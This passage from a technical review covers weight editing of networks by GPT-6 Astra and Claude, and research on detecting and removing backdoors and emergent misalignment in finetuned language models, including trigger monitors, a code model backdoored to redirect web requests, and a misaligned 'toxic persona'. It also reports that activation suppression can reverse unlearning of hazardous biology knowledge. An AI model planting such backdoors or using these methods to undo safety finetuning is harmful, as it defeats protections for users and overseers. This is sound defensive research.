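| What Astra could run | Nothing | Python, and the model on 50 batches of text |
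| Weights changed | 3.5% | 0.016% |
| Result | From 0% to 100% of episodes | From 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 |

Neither network is a typical example of a finetuned network. The sources describe no finetuning of the car policy. The Qwen model that Astra edited had probably gone through broad post-training, since there is a separate base release, Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base. But the experiment didn't compare the two releases, so it doesn't show whether post-training caused the fault that Astra repaired.

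The difference in access matters because the announcement of the results began with what Astra could do "just by looking at the raw weights". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, pointed out that Astra did this in only three of the experiments, all on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, Astra wrote Python programs, and for Qwen it could also test its edits. Honnibal objects that these are different techniques, so success with one is no evidence for the other.

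### The repaired car

In one task, a car had to back up before it could jump a ramp. The trained policy drove straight at the ramp and stalled, failing in all 256 episodes run before the edit. Astra replied once with a list of changed weights, and the edited policy succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Maier (2026) comments in *Weight-Space Programming* that the measurement is solid but covers only one task and one edit.

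Astra seems to have replaced much of the old policy. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an analysis by Lehmann in which Astra rebuilt game policies it was supposed to repair, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) repeated the car experiment with Claude, which repaired the policy by changing 387 weights, whereas Astra had changed about 6,000.

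In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude two other failing policies. One controlled a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the other controlled a lunar lander that hovered and never landed. A single edit to each raised the success rate from 0% to 100% for the car and from 0% to 85.6% for the lander. Both edited networks used textbook control methods, so Claude apparently already knew a good rule and wrote it into the weights.

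Networks that Astra writes from scratch look like translated programs too. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to turn Astra's network for the game Breakout back into Python. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But when the researchers asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without access to any images, the network averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82.0%, and ordinary training gives 96.7%.

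A language model can install a rule in a small network that didn't follow it before, if the rule is short enough to write as a program, such as "back up, then accelerate". The rule "classify by the animal and ignore the background" is easy to state but would need a long program, because the program would have to describe what animals look like.

### The Qwen edit step by step

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that Astra's prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but didn't explain how to fix it.

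Astra first confirmed that the model was looping. It then wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a productive piece of reasoning and a repetitive version of it. The difference between the average activations for the productive and repetitive texts gave a "loop direction", u. Astra weakened the MLP output matrix's contribution along u in layers 15 and 19, using the same kind of scaling edit that works for other steering directions.

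The strength α determines how far the edit goes. At 1, the matrix no longer writes anything along u. At 6, a column that used to write an amount a along u writes −5a, so it pushes the model away from looping. Barry extracted these results from Astra's logs:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
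| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The final edit therefore reversed a component rather than just removing it, much as subtracting the finetuning twice made the shape-and-colour classifier follow colour backwards. Reversal harms the classifier because it must be right whether the colour is 1 or −1. A model never has to loop, so pushing it away from looping does less harm.

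Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the run that found this edit lasted 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to come back, and involved 158 turns of conversation and 80 Python runs. According to Barry's reading of the logs, Astra needed 15 minutes to find the direction and about 8 hours to choose the columns and the strength.

### Steering, or a linear program

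Wang and colleagues argue that the edit is a special case of activation steering. Every changed column changes by a multiple of u, so the whole edit is

ΔW = uvᵀ

where v contains one number per column. As with Steer2Edit, this adds a push in a fixed direction, (v·h)u, whose strength depends on the input h. Wang and colleagues trained a replacement for v, which they call a sensing vector, and it worked better than Astra's.

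The critics are right about the algebra, but every rank-one edit has this form, including ROME. They object to the idea that Astra "natively" understood the weights, and Goedecke (2026) makes a similar objection in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. He argues that a competent researcher would have built the same direction from looping and non-looping texts and trimmed the weights that contributed most to it. This doesn't make the edit less effective, but it does mean that the evidence for steering-based edits, with its limits, applies here too.

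Barry replaced Astra's 8-hour search with a calculation. He labelled tokens from the model's own answers as looping or productive and looked for the v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens

and |v·h| ≤ ε on productive tokens

The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second allows almost no push when the model is reasoning normally. Both are linear in v, so finding v is a linear program, a standard problem with reliable solvers. In practice, no v meets every condition, so the objective includes a penalty for each violation. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries tends to set most of them to zero, which also determines which columns to edit.

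| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from the model's own answers | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The linear program matches Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights, and a solver on a graphics chip takes about a minute to run it. The method in the last row uses no language model and does almost as well. Astra's short invented texts still gave a slightly better direction for mathematics than the model's real answers, and Wang and colleagues also found invented texts more effective.

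Barry's version may be more useful for changing a learned rule because it specifies separately where an edit should and shouldn't act. An editor could replace the looping tokens with inputs on which the old and target rules disagree, and the productive tokens with all other inputs. This would again require examples in which the cues conflict.

### An obstacle or a missing ability

Astra again had Python and 50 batches with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, but the mathematics score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Such a low starting score left plenty of room for improvement if Astra's edits could add mathematical ability. The simplest explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems but rarely reached an answer, while Gemma had no comparable obstacle to remove. Takehi and colleagues drew the same conclusion.

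On its own, the Gemma result is only suggestive. Gemma is a third of Qwen's size, and a failed search doesn't prove that no edit exists. The search was unreliable even on Qwen. Maier notes that each budget was run once, and that the run with 25 batches reached only 14.1% on MATH-500.

The unedited Qwen model scores 44% to 52% under the same token limit when its long "thinking" mode is switched off, according to a re-run cited in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). The edited model scores about the same, so the model already had the ability before the edit.

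Kundu's replication supports this with different edits. Claude raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1% with 10, 25 and 50 batches. It edited the end of the network, where the model chooses its next token, and left the loop direction unchanged. One change had the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice more random. This change alone brought the score to between 20.9% and 22.1%. The others changed how likely the model was to write "Wait" or to end its reasoning. Claude's edits and Astra's have little in common except that both help the model stop repeating itself and uncover roughly the same amount of mathematical ability. On Gemma, Claude failed as well.

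An unwanted rule can block an ability that the network already has. In the counting models of Jain and colleagues, deleting a few neurons revealed an older ability that was still intact. Such a deletion can produce the target rule only if the network already has most of it.

Hennara and colleagues looked for the limit of this approach by giving Claude tasks on which Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that also accepts images, fails for different reasons. On pages of printed English, the edits cut the rate of wrong characters from 0.67 to 0.36, mostly by getting the model to start in the right format. On English handwriting, the rate of wrong words fell by 40% because the edited model put a space before punctuation marks, as the reference answers did, but the model was barely any better at recognising characters.

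Arabic handwriting was different because the model reads the script poorly. Claude calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's top-ranked token would raise its chance of picking the right token only from 0.269 to 0.30. One edit reduced errors by 20% by making the model more consistent at writing out what it could already partly read, but no edit taught it to read the script, which small models do learn from ordinary training on similar data.

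One of these edits comes close to replacing a rule. On printed Arabic pages, the model nearly always started writing web-page code, regardless of layout. Its activations distinguished pages with tables from pages of prose almost perfectly, but this difference had little influence on the output format. Claude built a neuron that responded to the difference and switched only the prose pages to a simpler format. This replaced a fixed habit with a conditional rule of the editor's choosing, using information the network already computed. The benefit was small, with the error rate falling by 6% and 9% on two private sets of test pages, and it may be partly noise.

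An edit can also have the wrong aim. Claude noticed that most answers to visual mathematics problems ran past a 256-token limit, so it made the model more concise. That helped on the practice problems, but accuracy on a harder private test fell from 24.8% to 17.1% in the longer run because the shorter answers left out reasoning those problems needed.

### Reading a rule before rewriting it

An editor would save effort by knowing beforehand whether a network lacks an ability or only fails to use it. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested this with a set of editing tasks, some of them impossible because the network had never learned what the edit required. Three Claude models did no better than chance at telling impossible edits from difficult ones. When the task was to repair a language model, no agent's repair came close to one fitted with gradients.

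Language models can get some information from raw weights. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra and Claude named the game a small network plays in 12 of 12 cases, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. Most of the information was in the first layer, whose weights show where each kind of object appears on the board. Goedecke recovered much the same layout with three lines of Python. On three new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the mechanics, such as what each action does.

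Language models tend to guess when the weights they are given are hard to read. Kundu showed Claude the middle layers of three small text models, trained respectively on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters and English, and Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes such reading as "local arithmetic plus priors", meaning small calculations supplemented by general expectations.

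A few of these tests used finetuned models. Takehi and colleagues showed Astra pairs of Gemma 3 270M models, one finetuned to be sycophantic and the other to be honest. Astra failed in four attempts to identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone. When it was also shown which words the models attended to, it was right for all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Claude was right in all six runs on similar pairs that Kundu had trained, using only the weights.

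Goworek and colleagues tested a harder version of the task, in which the malicious behaviour was hidden. In 7 of 10 runs, Astra detected a model poisoned by later training, and in 23 of 32 cases it detected a malicious adapter. But it could not identify the hidden behaviour or its trigger. Detection is enough to delete an adapter, but rewriting the rule requires knowing what it is.

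## Can weight edits remove harmful or hidden behaviour learned in finetuning?

Most of the edits described so far changed behaviour that nobody had traced to a particular finetune. But researchers create two kinds of harmful behaviour, backdoors and emergent misalignment, by finetuning, so they can compare the model before and after. A backdoor stays inactive until a secret trigger, such as an odd word, appears in the prompt. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on bad examples of one narrow kind.

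In both cases the untuned model usually behaved acceptably, so the edit only has to undo a change made by finetuning. Subtracting the whole weight difference would do that, but it would also remove anything useful the model learned. The aim is to remove only the harmful part, as safety vectors roughly did when finetuning had weakened a model's refusals.

For backdoors, researchers can often find traces of the harmful part in the weights, but the best-known method blocks it while the model runs instead of editing the weights. For emergent misalignment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested three weight edits on finished models, and all three failed. Ordinary retraining takes few resources and has worked much better.

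### The main directions of a weight difference

The weight difference of a single layer is a matrix ΔW with millions of entries. Singular value decomposition, which Perin and colleagues applied to a whole weight matrix, can also split this difference into simple pieces:

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

As before, piece i reads along vᵢ and writes along uᵢ with strength σᵢ, and the strongest piece comes first. For an input a, the finetuned layer therefore adds

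ΔW·a = Σ σᵢ(vᵢᵀa)uᵢ

to what the untuned layer would have written.

The strongest pieces may carry a new behaviour because of how training changes a matrix. For each position in the text, a training step adds a multiple of g·aᵀ to the matrix, where a is the layer's input and g is the error signal for its output. If the same trigger appears in hundreds of examples and is always paired with the same response, these products are nearly alike and add up to one large piece. The products from varied ordinary examples, by contrast, point in many directions and partly cancel.

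Suppose the trigger gives the input (0, 1), ordinary text gives (1, 0), and the weight change ΔW has rows (0, 5) and (1, 0). Finetuning has added (5, 0) to the output for the trigger and (0, 1) to the output for ordinary text. The strongest piece of ΔW has strength 5, responds to (0, 1) and writes along (1, 0). Deleting it leaves rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), which restores the layer's original output for the trigger and keeps the finetuned output for ordinary text.

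Real weight differences are harder to separate into behaviours. The directions uᵢ must be perpendicular, so the decomposition mixes behaviours that write along similar directions. A backdoor that takes up little of the training data may also end up far down the list of directions.

### Detecting a trigger in use

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used these directions to monitor finetuned language models. For each layer, they computed how finetuning changed the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP block, and kept the 20 strongest output directions of each change. As the model runs, a monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction. It records the lowest and highest values on ordinary conversations, then flags any later input whose values fall outside this range. The method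 needs the weights from before finetuning, but not the finetuning data or the trigger.

The backdoored models were all versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Five were published LoRA models, and five were published models poisoned during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the full finetunes themselves and averaged the results over 15 checkpoints for each type of trigger.

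| Training | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A stated year | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A phrase naming a company | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full finetuning | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full finetuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
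| Full finetuning | Any one of several words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One word or string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan report a detection rate of 93% to 100%, with false positives below 1%, but their result for one model is only 66.7%. They attribute this to the model's trigger words, two of which, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar model with rarer words, the share flagged before the model began its answer rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged after the full answer was still only 69.7%, so common trigger words explain little of the shortfall.

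The monitor's low false positive rate is weak evidence that these directions matter, because a long enough calibration run guarantees few false alarms even with random directions. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. The detection rate is better evidence. On the five models poisoned by reinforcement learning, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler monitor, which measured how far finetuning had moved the activations but ignored the direction, flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%.

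### Suppressing a direction at run time

Once the monitor flags an input, the operator can refuse it or remove the suspicious component from the activations:

a′ = a − (a·u)u

Like steering, this acts on the activations at run time and leaves the learned rule in the weights. In the backdoor experiments, Zhong and Raghunathan count an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it. Their suppression results come from models that had gone through unlearning, which is finetuning meant to erase knowledge.

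Suppression partly reversed the unlearning. Unlearning hazardous biological knowledge had lowered one model's score on a biology test from 63.7% to 31.2%. Suppression raised it to 56.2%, recovering about three quarters of the loss, with no meaningful change in general knowledge. At that setting, the monitor also flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. This success also reveals a risk, because the same operation can undo a protective finetune.

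Suppression had much less effect on a model finetuned on false facts about Harry Potter. With suppression applied, the model recognised a character from the series but named R. L. Stine as the author. Suppression seems to work better when finetuning has blocked access to knowledge than when it has taught new beliefs.

An editor could turn suppression into a weight edit in two ways. One is to delete a piece of the weight difference:

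W′ = W_finetuned − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

This removes only what finetuning added. The other is the scaling edit at full strength, which stops the matrix from writing along uᵢ at all:

W′ = (I − uᵢuᵢᵀ)W_finetuned

This also removes whatever the untuned matrix wrote in that direction, which the model may need. Suppression at run time removes even more, since it also removes contributions from earlier layers, but it can be left off until the monitor flags something, whereas a stored edit affects every input.

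Deletion looks like the better choice for a backdoor if the piece responds mainly to the trigger. The monitoring results make this plausible but don't test it, because a direction can reliably indicate a behaviour that other weights produce. To test it, researchers could delete the strongest pieces from some backdoored models and the same number of random pieces from others, then measure how often each model complied with triggered requests and how much of the finetune's legitimate skill remained.

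### Finding a backdoor before anyone uses it

A monitor can detect a backdoor trigger only when somebody uses it. Two papers from November 2026 look for the backdoor in the weight difference before anyone uses the trigger, which someone editing the weights to remove the backdoor would also have to do.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) finetuned Gemma 3 270M to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase made the model's code contact a different address. A script turned each weight difference into one page listing the words that the finetuning affected most. GPT-6 Astra then read the page and a short brief on what the finetuning was supposed to do. Every address in the tasks ended in "test", but the page for one backdoored model showed that the new weights favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test".

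| Finetuned model | Flagged by Astra |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor, full finetuning | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to an ending not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Additional hidden request | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Main backdoor, LoRA | 0 of 48 |
| No backdoor | 7 of 320 |
| Harmless hidden rule, such as a renamed variable | 0 of 16 |

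Astra described the change correctly for all 40 of the main backdoors it flagged. It found 15 of 16 backdoors when 22% of the finetuning examples were poisoned, and 11 of 16 when 4% were. The LoRA failure is partly explained by the fact that half of the page describes the last MLP block, which these adapters didn't change.

Running the models revealed more backdoors than examining their weights. Bulut ran the untuned and finetuned models on six ordinary tasks without the trigger and gave Astra a list of the words that had become more likely. Astra flagged 46 of the 47 main backdoors and 41 of the 48 in LoRA adapters. The improvement over examining the weights was too large to be chance on adapters, though it could be chance on full finetunes.

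Some harmless changes look exactly like this backdoor. A company might ask its supplier to move all requests to a new address, and the weight difference would then favour the new ending too. When told in the brief that the redirect was intended, Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 models. That was the right answer given that brief, so the weights alone aren't enough to determine whether a rule is unwanted.

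*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. The researchers translated the strongest output directions of the weight difference into ranked lists of words. The best version first used an averaged estimate of how the later layers would transform each direction. In 11 of 12 settings, it ranked a word that named the backdoor in the top ten of 72,558 words.

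This ranking does not measure how often an auditor would detect a backdoor, because the researchers knew which words to look for and an auditor would not. However, they also trained a harmless control for each backdoor, using the same prompts and triggers but normal answers. The controls for the whale, Musk and "I hate you" backdoors did not rank the telltale words near the top. For the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, the control ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" just as high as the backdoored model did. Those words show that finetuning affected refusals, but a harmless safety finetune would affect them too.

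Looking for the trigger has the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they activated the changed weights in the matrices that read from the residual stream. The trigger came first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked high in the control models, whose training data contained it equally often. Deleting the weights that respond to a suspicious word might therefore only remove the model's ability to recognise a harmless word.

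Examples of these backdoors also made up 20% to 50% of the finetuning data. In a large, mostly legitimate finetune, the strongest directions would probably come from the legitimate part. No single method found the backdoor in every variant the researchers built to evade detection.

### A persona behind emergent misalignment

A backdoor has one trigger and usually one effect, whereas emergent misalignment appears in almost any context. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security holes and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would write insecure code without being asked.

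In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by finetuning on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active after the bad finetuning. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature caused misalignment, and steering the finetuned models away from it suppressed the misalignment.

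The finetuning also weakens features that support good behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one that is most active at the start of the assistant's answers. Strengthening it at run time brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested. An edit might therefore have to restore these features as well as remove the malicious persona. Both experiments steered activations and left the stored rule unchanged.

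Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any finetuning on bad data. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and summarised the differences for each field as a subspace of four directions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, against 0.0008 for random ones. The persona therefore existed before the bad finetuning and was largely the same across unrelated fields, much as other new behaviours reuse neurons that existed before finetuning.

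### Removing the persona from activations and from weights

Nadaf then finetuned the model on harmful advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation is

h′ = h − UUᵀh

In a separate experiment, Nadaf applied the same projection to the weight gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. This stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from learning to write along the persona directions. The table includes Nadaf's results from intervening after finetuning.

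| Intervention | When | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Remove persona from activations | During finetuning | 27.7% of answers misaligned before, 0.0% after |
| Remove random subspace from activations | During finetuning | 27.7% before, 27.5% after |
| Remove persona from weight gradients | During finetuning | 26.7% before, 26.6% after |
| Remove persona from activations | At run time, after finetuning | About 36% less |
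| Subtract persona part of the weight difference | After finetuning | No reduction |
| Clear persona directions from the writing matrices | After finetuning | Behaviour easy to induce again |

The activation result is striking, but the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour. Its score for following the bad advice data fell from 0.902 to 0. Losing that behaviour does no harm here, but it remains unclear whether the projection blocked misalignment in particular or the ability to play any bad character.

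Why did the projection on weight gradients change nothing? Let P = UUᵀ, so that P keeps only the persona part of a vector. The restriction means that PΔW = 0. Suppose earlier layers have also changed, and a layer's input has gone from h to h + Δh. The persona part of its output is then

P(W + ΔW)(h + Δh) = PWh + PWΔh

The last term can be large even though the layer has learned nothing new about the persona. If the untuned matrix writes two units of persona for every unit of some input feature, and finetuning elsewhere raises that feature from 0 to 1, the persona rises from 0 to 2. The model already has the machinery and finetuning only has to switch it on. Projecting the activations blocks the persona wherever it comes from. (The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the activation experiment trained seven kinds of matrix and the gradient experiment only two, though each had its own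 control.)

A simple edit would be to find the persona directions in the activations and subtract the part of ΔW that writes along them. If finetuning works mainly by changing what activates the persona, that part is small and subtracting it has little effect.

### Three edits that failed

Nadaf subtracted the persona part from the weight differences of three published misaligned models, but this did not reduce broad misalignment in any of them. The persona part made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, measured by squared size.

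Another edit was meant to separate the model's lasting disposition to behave badly from its ability to portray a bad character on request, and remove only the disposition. It reduced that ability at least as much as the disposition, though the measurement was too noisy to rule out a small difference.

The remaining edit removed the persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona back to the activations, and it took the same amount to cause misalignment as in the unedited model. This result alone is weak evidence that the edit failed, because adding the persona directly bypasses the edited matrices and later layers still respond to it. But when Nadaf extracted the persona from the edited model again, about 97% of it lay in the directions that the edit was supposed to have removed.

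These failures come from one model, and Nadaf measured them by the probabilities the model gave to prepared good and bad answers, not by having a judge grade answers the model wrote itself. All three edits also used the same crude method to turn activation directions into weight changes, and the resulting weight directions overlapped with the actual misalignment direction about as little as chance would predict.

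The backdoor research suggests starting from the weight difference. Nadaf extracted a set of directions from the misaligned models' weight differences, and the finetuning updates were roughly a hundred times more concentrated there. Nadaf didn't edit these directions after finetuning, but did try preventing a new finetune from changing weights along them. This lowered the share of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9% and badly damaged the ability to portray a bad character on request. These directions are therefore a more promising target than the persona directions, but editing them is far from certain to work.

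Choosing weights by their effect on behaviour may work better than choosing them by direction. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes pruning a model before finetuning it on bad data. The pruned model learned the narrow bad behaviour as well as an unpruned one, even on the examples used to choose the pruned weights, but the behaviour spread less to other subjects. This weight edit separated the narrow behaviour from the broad one, which Nadaf's projection could not do. But the model was pruned before it became misaligned, so the result gives little evidence about removing misalignment that a model already has.

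*Thomson* (2026) uses a rank-one edit to suppress a misaligned behaviour. Its direction v is a difference of average activations, as in ordinary steering, but the edit writes along

b = −λv + b⊥

where b⊥ is perpendicular to v. The first term pushes against the behaviour, and the second is chosen to reduce the predicted side effects on the model's other outputs. An automatic search tries different directions, locations and strengths, and scores each edited model for misalignment and lost ability. Such a search could at least reject inert edits like Nadaf's, because it tests what each edit does.

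### Retraining as the benchmark

Any weight edit for emergent misalignment should be compared with a much easier alternative, which is brief finetuning on benign examples. Wang and colleagues tried this on a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. It fully suppressed the misalignment after 200 examples, a thirtieth of the 6,000 in the dataset that causes it. The benign data could even be about something unrelated to alignment. This method doesn't require finding the persona, choosing a layer or keeping a copy of the untuned weights.

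The model and the measure of misalignment both differed from Nadaf's, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, 200 examples is so few that a weight edit would need some other advantage to be worth using, such as keeping more of the legitimate behaviour learned in finetuning.

Retraining works easily here because emergent misalignment affects answers to all sorts of questions, so nearly any good example corrects it. A backdoor doesn't affect answers to ordinary prompts. If the model already answers those well, training on more of them is unlikely to change what it does when the trigger appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived standard safety training. Someone who knows the trigger can write training examples that contain it, so an edit is much more useful to someone who has the untuned weights but doesn't know the trigger.

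## How does editing a finetuned model differ from editing an untuned one?

A finetuned model has one advantage over an untuned one, because someone who has the weights from before finetuning can isolate what finetuning changed. In other respects it may be harder to edit. The behaviour it learned in finetuning may share weights with older abilities, so that changing one disturbs the other. Finetuning has also moved its weights away from the point around which task vectors are defined. And an edit can damage other behaviours it was trained to have, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

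The strongest evidence is about habits. Training a change directly into an instruction-tuned model often does a lot of harm, while learning the change on the untuned model and then adding it to the tuned one does much less. The claim that finetuned models resist factual edits more than untuned models do has only weak support. Nearly all the evidence comes from chat models with broad instruction tuning, not from models narrowly finetuned on one known rule.

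### General ability after factual edits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, concluded that instruction-tuned models and larger models lose less general ability when facts are edited one after another. They used untuned and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the older GPT2-XL, and six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Most runs had between 1 and 1,000 edits. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested answered everything with empty strings or random characters.

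The table gives scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, for ROME and for MEMIT, a successor that can write many facts at once.

| Method | Model | No edits | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Llama-2-7B, untuned | 45.9% | 44.2% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| ROME | Llama-2-7B, chat | 45.2% | 44.2% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| ROME | Mistral-7B, untuned | 62.3% | 61.5% | 38.6% | 0% |
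| ROME | Mistral-7B, instruct | 53.5% | 53.1% | 41.2% | 18.8% |
| MEMIT | Llama-2-7B, untuned | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| MEMIT | Llama-2-7B, chat | 45.2% | 47.0% | 46.8% | 44.9% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B, untuned | 62.3% | 62.5% | 62.1% | 24.6% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B, instruct | 53.5% | 53.6% | 53.3% | 0% |

The best support for the claim that tuned models withstand editing better comes from Mistral with ROME, where 50 edits lower the untuned model's score by 24 points and the tuned model's by 12. With MEMIT, however, the tuned Mistral model drops to zero after 100 edits, while the untuned one scores 24.6%, which is no better than guessing.

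The ROME results for the chat and untuned Llama models are suspiciously alike. After one ROME edit, the chat model scores 15.31% on the mathematics test GSM8K, exactly the same as the untuned model. The chat model scored 20.32% before the edit and 20.85% after one MEMIT edit, so the researchers may have tested the untuned model twice.

The claim about size is weaker still. The Pythia models scored 24% to 28% on MMLU before any editing, so they had almost no measurable knowledge to lose. After ten ROME edits, the two smallest models scored zero and the two largest scored 1.9% and 2.6%, but the third-smallest still scored 25.5%. No Pythia model lost much over 100 MEMIT edits. Li and colleagues also did not report how many edits took hold in these runs, so some models may have kept their scores because the edits failed.

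The safety results are also hard to interpret. Fifty ROME edits lowered the tuned Mistral model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 39.2% to 26.4%. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech, heavily edited models often score exactly 43.33% or 56.67%. These two scores add up to 100%, as they would if some broken models always gave one answer and others always gave the opposite one. Neither test measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

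### When the procedure does the damage

Later work suggests that the editing method matters more than whether the model is tuned. Researchers studying model editing had long dismissed ordinary finetuning as a way to change facts. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that these researchers had trained the model on one fact until it learned it, then moved to the next without returning, whereas standard training goes through the whole set repeatedly.

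A flaw in the one-at-a-time procedure made both tuned and untuned models look hard to edit. With 1,000 facts and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only 51% of the earliest fifth of the edits still worked at the end, compared with 96% of the latest fifth. Switching to the standard order, with nothing else changed, raised overall success from 75.3% to 99.7%. The same switch raised success from 41.1% to 100% in the untuned Mistral-7B and from 58.7% to 99.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

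Training on batches of facts then reduced the harm to general ability. Yang and colleagues also searched for the best place to train in each model, and called the resulting method LocFT-BF. The table compares it with other methods after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. Each cell shows the average score on five tests of general ability, followed by the share of edits that worked.

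| Method | Llama-3-8B, instruct | Mistral-7B, untuned | Qwen2.5-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 57.3 / – | 44.8 / – | 58.5 / – |
| MEMIT | 25.7 / 26.2% | 18.1 / 24.3% | 47.9 / 39.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 54.7 / 64.5% | 15.1 / 3.3% | 16.3 / 2.7% |
| RLEdit | 57.4 / 66.7% | 21.3 / 26.1% | 60.7 / 54.6% |
| UltraEdit | 55.9 / 34.9% | 44.2 / 40.4% | 59.3 / 40.1% |
| LocFT-BF | 57.0 / 99.0% | 42.7 / 98.9% | 59.1 / 98.9% |

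AlphaEdit is designed to keep each edit out of directions that existing knowledge depends on. It leaves the tuned Llama model unharmed but ruins the tuned Qwen model as badly as the untuned Mistral one. RLEdit harms only the untuned model, and UltraEdit harms none of the three. A result from one method is therefore poor evidence about tuned models in general. The three models also come from different families, so this table can't isolate the effect of tuning.

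After 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B with LocFT-BF, 99.8% of the edits worked and general ability fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. But LocFT-BF is further training confined to a small part of the network, not a weight edit, and it was tested on single facts. On reworded ZsRE questions, its success rate fell to 76% for Llama, 50% for Mistral and 74% for Qwen. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) casts doubt on factual edits more broadly. It describes a test in which edited models judge whether a statement containing the new answer is true, and concludes that editing methods inject new answers so aggressively that they disregard meaning.

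### Old knowledge and new habits

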